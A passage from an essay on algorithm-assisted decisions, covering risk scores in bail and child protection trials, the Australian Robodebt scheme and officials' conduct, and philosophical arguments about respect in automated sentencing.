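Unlike the studies of Kentucky and Virginia, Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomized trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy, including how much misconduct the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court.

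In preliminary data, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but racial differences did not change substantially.

A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in slightly less than 70% of cases. A comparison with cases in which the judge had no assessment suggests that most of these decisions would have been the same without one.

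A small average effect could hide larger effects that cancel out. The assessment might have made the judge harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others, as the scores did in Green and Chen's bail task, and the tentative differences between men and women would be consistent with this. The trial also covered only one county, and judges elsewhere varied greatly in how they used their scores. But it is the only one of these court studies that randomized who got an assessment, and it found little evidence that the assessment made the judge weigh harms differently.

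### What judges have that the public does not

Green and Chen acknowledge that their participants were not judges, but argue that professionals have many of the same weaknesses. They describe an experiment in which 340 judges passed imaginary sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a well-off one. But the experiment recorded only decisions, so it can't show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or their views about how much risk should matter.

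The participants in the bail task spent about 19 minutes on the experiment and knew only seven facts about each defendant. Many had probably never thought about how dangerous someone must be before it is right to jail him, so a percentage on the screen could easily influence a view they were forming on the spot. A judge has made the decision thousands of times and may have a settled view, as Virginia's judges apparently did about youth. Judges may also resent the software. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea that the tools might replace or monitor them.

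Unlike judges, the online participants in Green and Chen's experiment had no reputation to lose, so protection from blame can't explain their results. If the loan result is right, it is evidence that the score changed what participants cared about without their noticing, though perhaps only while it was on the screen. The bail result could be explained by a narrower spread of estimates, which would be a change in beliefs alone. In Kentucky, the most likely change was in judges' incentives.

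Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving judges imaginary cases in Green and Chen's design, with some judges estimating risk and others deciding whether to release defendants. They could tell half of the deciders that their names would appear beside their decisions. If a recommendation to release made only the named judges more lenient, they were probably using it to protect themselves from blame. If it made the anonymous judges equally lenient without changing the other group's estimates of risk, fear of blame would be a poor explanation.

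## Child protection workers who kept their own judgment alongside a risk score

Virginia's judges kept sparing young offenders whose scores rated them likely to reoffend, but sentencing records don't show what the judges looked at before deciding. Child protection research provides better evidence about attention. In one American county, a software fault showed workers wrong risk scores, and researchers could check whether the workers noticed. In another, teams took notes as they discussed cases, and saw a score for only some of them. Given the flight simulator results, one might expect complacency in both counties.

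### How a hotline call becomes an investigation

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a teacher or relative worried about a child can call a hotline. A call screener writes down the allegation, talks to people who know the family and looks the family up in county records. She then recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor decides. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but in most cases the workers can choose.

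The records can contain hundreds of items about a family, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed them into a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated each child's chances of being taken into care and of being reported again, and showed the highest score for the family. If any child scored 18 or more for being taken into care, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still decide against an investigation. Until 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation such as "neglect", the tool used nothing the caller had said.

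### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After the launch, faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for families who did have a history, so the tool displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, but they chose different kinds of report. Among reports that a correct score would have marked mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

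Workers investigated 66% of the time when the screen showed "mandatory", and slightly less often, 57% of the time, when it showed "mandatory" by mistake. The 57% doesn't measure how often workers deferred to the tool, because the wrongly marked families probably had fairly high correct scores, and workers would have investigated many of them anyway.

Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have been marked "mandatory" about equally often regardless of what the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. So the workers avoided most of the omission errors that the fault could have caused, but not as many of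 the commission errors.

The workers' suspicions also seem to have been sound. The county later provided services to more than half of the families investigators visited in the 11–15 band whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

The fault affected the score but not the records, so workers who looked a family up could still see the history missing from the score. The results are good evidence that workers kept checking the records, but they might overstate how perceptive the workers were, because the researchers recalculated the scores from records that could have changed in the meantime. If an investigation added damaging details to a family's file, the original score would later look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault.

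### The racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool. The county later sent the researchers better data, and the *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022) repeated the comparison. The table gives the updated share of children investigated.

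| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only "mandatory" children | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers' main comparison is between 17.9 and 7.1. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because investigating every high-risk child would have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated. But the last row suggests that this difference doesn't explain the result. If the county had investigated only the children marked mandatory, about a quarter of the total, the gap would still have been larger than the workers'.

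The workers therefore prevented a gap that the tool would have produced if it had made the decisions alone. They didn't noticeably narrow the gap that existed before the tool was introduced, and the county never proposed letting the tool decide alone.

It is also unclear whether the workers were trying to be fair. In a 2022 post about the study, the research lab GroupLens quotes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to how the family was living now. A worker who ignores old convictions for that reason will narrow the gap if Black parents have more of them, even if she never thinks about race.

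### What workers said about the tool

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers described paying the kind of attention that their responses to the wrong scores had suggested. They asked who was calling and why, since separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which can raise the score even when the child is in no danger. In one case, they discounted a high score because it seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting.

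The county deliberately told workers little about how the tool worked, for fear that they would manipulate what they entered. Workers tried to figure it out themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Many believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but a larger number of children lowered it. One worker was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. In these ways, workers turned some of their attention from the family to the tool.

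Workers also felt pressure to agree with the tool. They knew that analysts discussed in monthly meetings how often workers overrode mandatory labels, and some said they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgment. They had to write an explanation to override a mandatory label, which they found tedious. When they criticised a score, the replies mostly defended it. They thought they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

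A supervisor who believes that a child is safe may still order an investigation because someone is counting her overrides. She has formed her own judgment, so she isn't deferring to the tool. She is responding to a penalty that applies to any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. She still attends to the case, but her judgment no longer affects what happens to the family. Some of the investigations that followed a mandatory label may have been of this kind, so workers probably disagreed with the tool more often than they overrode it.

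After five years with the tool, the workers' aims had changed less than their decisions. They still mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicts what will happen to the child over two years. Some thought predicting the longer term wasn't part of their job. Others thought the prediction could be useful but didn't know how to combine it with what they had heard on the phone. Focusing on immediate safety isn't obviously better, though, because a child whose neglect builds up slowly may never seem to be in immediate danger.

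### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies can show that workers kept using their own judgment, but not whether children were better off. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested how a similar tool affected children in a large Colorado county.

Teams of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, meet there on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. One member looks up records while another takes notes, and they talk until they all agree on whether to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. It used almost entirely information that the team could look up, and nothing about the current allegation. Workers knew this, and their training included examples to discourage them from deciding on the score alone.

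From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households with a total of 4,681 children to have risk scores shown or not. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member opened the tool, which displayed either the scores or nothing. Teams recorded the scores in at least 73% of the cases where the tool displayed them.

Because much abuse never comes to light, Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records. Their index combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. With the tool, harm on this index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county removed from home scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the others. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper, from January 2025, put the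 fall in injuries at 29%.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and having it didn't make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children the teams decided not to investigate also went on to suffer somewhat less harm when the team had a score, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

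The results on disparities are weaker. Without the tool, girls, Hispanic children and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. Black children also appeared to, though that finding is less certain. With the tool, these differences shrank by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain the reductions. Earlier versions of the paper reported them as highly significant because the researchers' software ran the test incorrectly. Teams without scores investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, while teams with scores investigated both groups at about the same rate. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

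Evidence from Allegheny is consistent with this. Grimon and Mills report that a 2024 version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that racial gaps there narrowed when workers had the tool. The study compares decisions before and after the launch, and two of its authors helped develop the tool.

### Whether the score freed attention

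Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, which let them think about how the new allegation fitted into it. If so, the score improved their attention to the case, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about deference.

The teams' notes provide some support for this. When teams had a score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings, other children or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Discussions were no shorter, so if the tool saved time, the teams spent that time on the same case.

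But these words are an imperfect sign of attention to what the tool left out. The time words include "history", "past" and "previous", and the score summarised a family's history. The tool also gave each child a separate score, so a note-taker who recorded that the older child had scored 17 might have added to the count of family words without anyone discussing the family more. And the notes had not changed much overall. A statistical model that used their topics to predict whether a team had been given a score did only slightly better than guessing.

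The pattern of decisions is more persuasive, because teams that saw scores chose better without choosing higher-scoring cases. They must have been using something other than the score. Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", where extra thought would help most. Teams without scores had opened the tool too, so opening it can't explain the difference. Seeing a number, whatever its value, might still have reminded people to take the family's history seriously, and Grimon and Mills can't rule this out.

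Only some households had scores, so the same workers also decided cases without them throughout the trial. This gave them regular practice at judging for themselves, which they would lose if every case came with a score. The researchers found that the benefit was fairly steady over the first three quarters of the trial, but they can't say how years of routine use would affect it.

### Disputes about what counts as harm

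The case for the Colorado tool depends on the hospital index. All six of its components fell, but none of them by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. The most direct measure, a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment, is so rare that its estimated 16% fall is almost no evidence (p = 0.585). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index that combines them. Parents who fear the authorities may also avoid hospitals, which would look like a reduction in harm. Total hospital visits didn't fall significantly, though, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

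Measures that come from the agency itself have a different problem. If a child's removal from home counts as proof that the child was at risk, the agency's decisions confirm its own predictions. These measures also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Cheng and colleagues first found that the Allegheny tool alone would have been 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, judged by the outcomes it predicts. Using newly prepared data, Stapleton and colleagues found the workers 2 points more accurate, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

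Another randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, showed a different pattern across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment and no sign of wider racial gaps. The benefit seems to have come from acting on the score, so a tool can apparently help children without freeing anyone's attention for other things. But a fall in reports is hard to interpret when more children have left home, because the people who would have reported their parents may no longer see the children.

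### Families with long public records

None of these measures counts the harm to families from unnecessary investigations, which can be intrusive and traumatic. Families who have had a lot of contact with public agencies are most exposed to this harm. One Allegheny supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that records of people's crimes and use of public assistance stay in the system and drive the score, although they don't show that anyone is mistreating the child. (The county stopped using welfare records in the score in 2018, but it still used criminal and some mental health records.) *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* describes researchers' argument that agencies watch some families more closely than others, and that tools such as Allegheny's build the results of that surveillance into their scores.

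A careful worker can only partly correct for this. She can notice that a conviction is ten years old, but she can't know what went unreported in a richer family. In Allegheny, the mandatory label also means that her office must explain any decision not to investigate a family with a long record.

### Why these workers may have kept looking

Grimon and Mills think team discussion may have helped in Colorado. It doesn't seem essential, because in Allegheny one screener and one supervisor handle each case, although they often talk to colleagues in their shared office. Larger teams in Colorado didn't reduce harm detectably more than smaller ones, and having a co-pilot made no measurable difference to the students in the flight simulator.

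Workers' real power to override the score probably matters more. The Colorado tool made no recommendation, and workers didn't have to explain why they departed from its score. Allegheny's workers had less freedom, and they were the ones who described giving in. In Athey and colleagues' model, people try harder when they can act on what they find, so a worker who expects to lose an argument with the analysts has less reason to make calls about a case.

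Experience of working without the tool may also help workers keep their own judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screeners, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers who had done the job without scores. If that is because newer workers defer more, the independence in the early data could disappear as senior workers retire. Four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

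The clearest difference from the flight simulator is that the workers could learn things from a caller's allegation that the score was never meant to include. The simulator's gauges showed the same events that the aid announced, so looking at them was useful only when the aid had failed. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the chance that the score points to the wrong decision stays high even when the software works perfectly, because a family with a terrible history may be the subject of a trivial complaint. The workers also had to listen to the call to do their job.

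This condition could weaken as the tools improve. Allegheny added allegation categories to the score because workers asked for them, but Grimon and Mills suggest that designers might do better to leave some information out of the score for workers to assess themselves. A score that included everything in the call would probably be more accurate, but it would give the screener less reason to ask who else lives in the house.

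## Robodebt and the officials who ran an automated debt scheme

Allegheny's call screeners still had to listen to the call, so they could learn things the score left out. The Australian government tried to remove that kind of contact from its work on welfare overpayments. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and used a simple rule to decide whether people had been overpaid. The rule was unlawful and often wrong, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

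Robodebt was delegation more than deference, because in most cases no official had a decision to make. A lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that it was also not technically AI. But the record of what officials knew and did is unusually full. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview of the scheme.

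### How the scheme produced a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the tax office's figures with what people had reported. If the two didn't match, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the tax office's figure, software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. If the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

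Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the second half. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. The software treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$50, so the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, she is given a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

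Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been accurate for this woman if her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, but employers only had to give the financial year. Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, points out in an Austaxpolicy article that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

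Recipients could disprove a debt, but they had to find the evidence themselves. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Other recipients had moved and never saw the letter. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging.

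Even a truthful answer could produce a debt. If the woman in the example confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 from that employer that year, the software would average the amount, and nobody would have warned her.

### The checks that officials removed

Before Robodebt, Human Services selected the mismatches that seemed most likely to be real overpayments, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more detail. Officers averaged a recipient's income only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched what they had really earned.

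Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old rate of about 20,000 files a year, this would have taken about 43 years, so the savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people to respond online. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week.

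The officers who remained had less power to correct mistakes. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. A Senate committee report reprinted by barnoldlaw (2022) describes a woman with a brain injury whose record showed that recovery of her debt should pause while it was under review. The committee gives her case as an example of staff being unable to override an automated process.

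Information Age reports that the Royal Commission considered the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm. But human involvement alone did not prevent harm. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff also relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts against people who didn't respond.

### Warnings and targets

Some officials had doubts from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) names one who worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her reservations but felt too pressed for time to hold the proposal back. The table shows some later warnings. The Department of Social Services, listed there, was responsible for welfare policy.

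| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The submission to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not make contact | Human Services launched the full scheme without properly evaluating the pilots |
| January 2017 | The whistleblower described several causes of wrong debts | A media statement called the claims incorrect, although the department had seen the need for a new manual check |
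| Various dates | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services dealt with those individual cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice put into final form or acted on it |

The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme so that people could correct the figures, although the proposal had always included that opportunity. In April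 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

Managers had little reason to look for wrong debts. The scheme's decision-makers measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, as the extracts from Self Employed Australia show. Throughout 2016, they reported these successes to the minister but not staff concerns or faults in the system. A later public service inquiry found that senior leaders were intimidating and that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024).

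The formula for a decision threshold, W/(W + L), shows what such targets reward. Here W is the weight on charging someone who owes nothing, and L is the weight on missing a real overpayment. If a manager's success depends only on reviews and savings, charging the wrong person doesn't hurt her career, so W is zero in that respect. That makes the threshold zero, and the weakest evidence of an overpayment is enough to charge someone. She might privately care a great deal about wrong debts, but the targets give her no reason to act on that.

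### The harm and the inquiries

In late 2016 and early 2017, newspapers reported that families were getting debt notices at Christmas and that a young man had died by suicide. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people with alleged Robodebt debts who had died by suicide. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some of their mothers gave evidence. None of these deaths led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

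In September 2019, the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped relying solely on averaging two months later. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The scheme never saved as much as the government had promised.

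The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In 2024, the public service inquiry found that two former heads of Human Services had broken the service's code of conduct, Kathryn Campbell 12 times and Renée Leon 13 times, as SBS reported.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026, its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 during work on the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators did not refer either of them for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. They found that the other four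 had not engaged in corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister.

### Whether the system changed the officials or suited them

Running the system may have changed what the officials cared about, so that people who would once have phoned a recipient came to see only mismatches and savings. Or ministers and senior officials may have already wanted savings and chosen a system that would produce them. Either could result in callous officials running a harsh system, so it matters whether the focus on savings came before the system or after it.

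For senior officials, the order of events supports the second explanation. The governing coalition came to power in September 2013 and ranked budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. In July 2014, a minister proposed a government-wide plan to recover debts, and in January 2015 Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at Human Services designed the scheme in this climate. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) similarly describes the scheme as a product of political culture. Withnell misled his colleagues before the scheme had raised any debts, so running it can't have caused his dishonesty.

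But some of the people who helped may not have cared much about savings. The director who shared his colleague's doubts in 2014 seems to have been short of time. The Royal Commission concluded that Human Services' chief lawyer had not warned executives about the legal risk because she knew they didn't want to hear it. (She was one of the four whom the anti-corruption investigators cleared of corrupt conduct.) Officials like these may have cared about the recipients and the law, but not enough to risk their careers.

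Others may have honestly believed the method was normal. Averaging was a long-standing practice, as Morrison (2026) emphasises in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, but the department had used it sparingly and with human checks. That history is a poor excuse for anyone who had read the 2014 advice, though it could explain why others didn't ask questions.

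Most of the evidence that officials' motives changed comes from later events. The public service inquiry concluded that officials "lost their objectivity" in pursuing an operational objective, according to The New Daily (2024). Social Services' conduct fits this description. In 2014 its lawyers warned that the scheme might be unlawful, and in 2017 its officials misled the Ombudsman about that warning. By then the scheme had raised tens of thousands of doubtful debts, and a truthful answer could have ended it, so the scheme gave officials a new reason to be dishonest. But an unlawful scheme run entirely by hand would have given them the same reason, and the lawyers who gave the warning were not the officials who misled the Ombudsman.

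There is much less evidence about the motives of front-line staff. Macdonald reports that some of those who felt silenced left the public service. The department also brought in many people on short-term contracts to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly. If the people who care most leave, a workforce can become less caring without any individual changing.

Comparing the same officers' habits before and after automation could have shown whether individuals changed. In the manual version of 2015, staff applied much the same rule without the software, so including it would have helped separate the effect of the software from that of the rule.

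Robodebt is much better evidence that officials chose a system to suit their aims than that the system changed those aims. The software clearly let officials pursue their aims further. Managers no longer needed thousands of officers to judge that a debt was real, and an officer who thought it wasn't could do little about it.

### Agency laundering

Officials who choose a system to suit their aims may also use it to hide those aims. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but doesn't want to face the anger of its teachers. She hands the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it. When the teachers complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

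A person launders her agency, on their definition, when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area, such as the curriculum.
2. She makes sure that another person, group or process is partly the cause of what happens there.
3. She attributes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she caused the result herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for something that was her responsibility.

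The fifth condition is meant to exclude honest delegation. If the head of department appoints a committee because she believes in democratic decisions, she only has to explain the appointment, even if she can guess the result.

Robodebt's software meets most of these conditions. Human Services was responsible for the debts, used the software to help produce them, and defended the results as sound. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters gave no basis for the debts. People therefore could not easily demand a justification. But it is harder to argue that the software hid the department's role. In 2018, officials told the Ombudsman that they averaged income only when people had failed to provide information, which put the responsibility on recipients rather than on the software.

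The 2017 legal opinion is a closer match. Social Services needed an opinion that averaging was lawful, and one of its own lawyers provided it. In a passage quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the opinion. Like the committee, the lawyer was supposed to give an independent judgment, and officials could present the conclusion as the lawyer's rather than their own.

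Agency laundering therefore doesn't require software. It doesn't require a change of motive either, since the head of department wants to abolish the subject before she appoints anyone. People in the die-roll experiments may have used a machine to feel less guilty, but someone who launders her agency may feel just as guilty and only want to avoid questions.

### Who took the blame

Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes a different way responsibility can be misplaced. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little power to control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

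Robodebt's compliance officers were in a position to be blamed for the scheme's failures, because they dealt with people whose debts they had not calculated and sometimes couldn't correct. Some senior officials did try to pass responsibility down. They gave junior staff unsustainable workloads and later used those workloads to explain why the department had neglected the scheme's risks, according to InDaily. But the official findings of misconduct and corruption were mainly against senior people. If the inquiries had stopped in April 2017, when the Ombudsman accepted the department's account, junior staff might have taken more of the blame.

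For most of the time the scheme ran, the recipients took the blame. The 10% penalty made sense only if they had failed to report a change in their income, and the department assumed they had because of the income averaging. Elish was describing people who operate a system, so the recipients don't quite fit her account, but they had even less control over the system than the staff did.

### Indifference, enforcement and care

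Zacka, a political theorist who studied front-line welfare workers in the United States, describes three dispositions they can fall into. An indifferent official processes claims efficiently and keeps her distance. An enforcer looks for people who are cheating. A caregiver tries to meet each person's needs, sometimes at the expense of those still waiting. Zacka thinks that each disposition is a distortion if it takes over, and that good officials keep all three in balance.

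Vredenburgh, a philosopher, compares AI in public administration to an indifferent bureaucrat. She worries that it could give a whole agency a single disposition where there used to be a mixture. Robodebt fits the second part of this well. Under the old system, one compliance officer might have been suspicious and another might have spent an hour helping someone find a payslip, but the software averaged everyone's income in much the same way. (A mixture has its own unfairness, since what happens to a recipient depends on which officer she gets.)

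The comparison with an indifferent bureaucrat is less convincing. An indifferent official who followed the law would have checked the income of the woman in the example for each fortnight and found that she owed nothing. Robodebt was closer to Zacka's enforcer, because it counted silence as evidence of an overpayment. That suspicion came from the people who designed the scheme, which might have done much less harm if they had merely been indifferent and followed the law.

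The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior staff spend time in front-line service, that managers respond to front-line workers' feedback, and that vulnerable people have more chances to get help in person. These changes could make officials care more about recipients, or just make it easier for those who already care to act on what they know.

Robodebt was crude, unlawful and unfair, so we can't judge fair systems by it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, argue that a procedure wrongs people if they could not reasonably endorse it. They think this depends on how reliable the procedure is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. Robodebt does badly on all three, whatever its officials felt. Suppose instead that the department had software that checked payslips for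 every fortnight, raised only debts that people owed, and explained each one clearly. The woman in the example would never get a letter. A man who had received too much benefit would get a correct one, even though no official had thought about him.

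## What may be wrong with a correct decision that no person considered

A man who gets a correct letter about a debt might not mind that no official thought about him, but he would probably mind more if he were going to prison. Suppose a court's sentencing software always recommends the sentence a panel of careful, fair-minded judges would have agreed on. The software recommends 24 months for a man who has pleaded guilty to burglary, and the judge imposes that sentence without opening his file.

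A careful judge would have given him the same sentence, so he won't spend an extra day in prison because of what this judge did. She isn't being reckless with his liberty either, because she knows the software has a good record. If she has done something wrong, it must be in how she reached the decision.

No real software is this good, and perhaps none could be. Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people have to choose what counts as success for any such software. For example, a bank may set up its credit software mainly to avoid bad loans, and the software then works as intended when it turns away some people who would have repaid. But she thinks the judge would be failing the burglar even if the software were perfect, so the imaginary court is a fair test of her view.

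### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from a 1977 article by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. The judge owes the burglar this respect whatever he has done, and she shows it by taking seriously the fact that he is a person when deciding what to do with him.

Susienka thinks that respecting someone takes more than reaching the right answer when the decision is about their life, health or liberty. Someone has to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means understanding what it will do to this man's life, endorsing it as right for him, and taking responsibility for it. She argues that software can't do this because it lacks self-awareness, emotions and human vulnerability. The judge could have done it but didn't, so no one bore the moral weight of this decision.

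The judge's indifference is a failure because of her role. A stranger who never thinks about the burglar does him no wrong, but a judge has duties to the defendant in front of her, as a doctor has to her patient. This problem differs from the familiar worry that nobody will be accountable when a machine makes a mistake, because here the software has made no mistake and everyone knows who the judge is.

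One could object that a court sentencing everyone by software would treat them all as equals. Susienka replies that it would treat them all the same without recognising any of them. That seems true, but it doesn't show that a court owes defendants recognition.

Two examples give her more support. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher borrows the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a best man who gets someone else to write his wedding speech. This seems disrespectful even if the speech is better than his own would have been, because part of the point is for him to say what he thinks of his friend. Sentencing may be similar. A court condemns what the burglar did as well as locking him up, and it is strange to be condemned by someone who doesn't know what you did. This reason applies less to the welfare office, because someone who claims disability benefit wants the money, not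 the caseworker's opinion of him.

The other example comes from Schuster and Lazar's *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*. A babysitter stares at her phone all evening while the child puts herself to bed and sleeps soundly. A more attentive babysitter would have done nothing different, but the first babysitter was still negligent. Schuster and Lazar conclude that paying attention can be one of the duties of a role, whatever the results.

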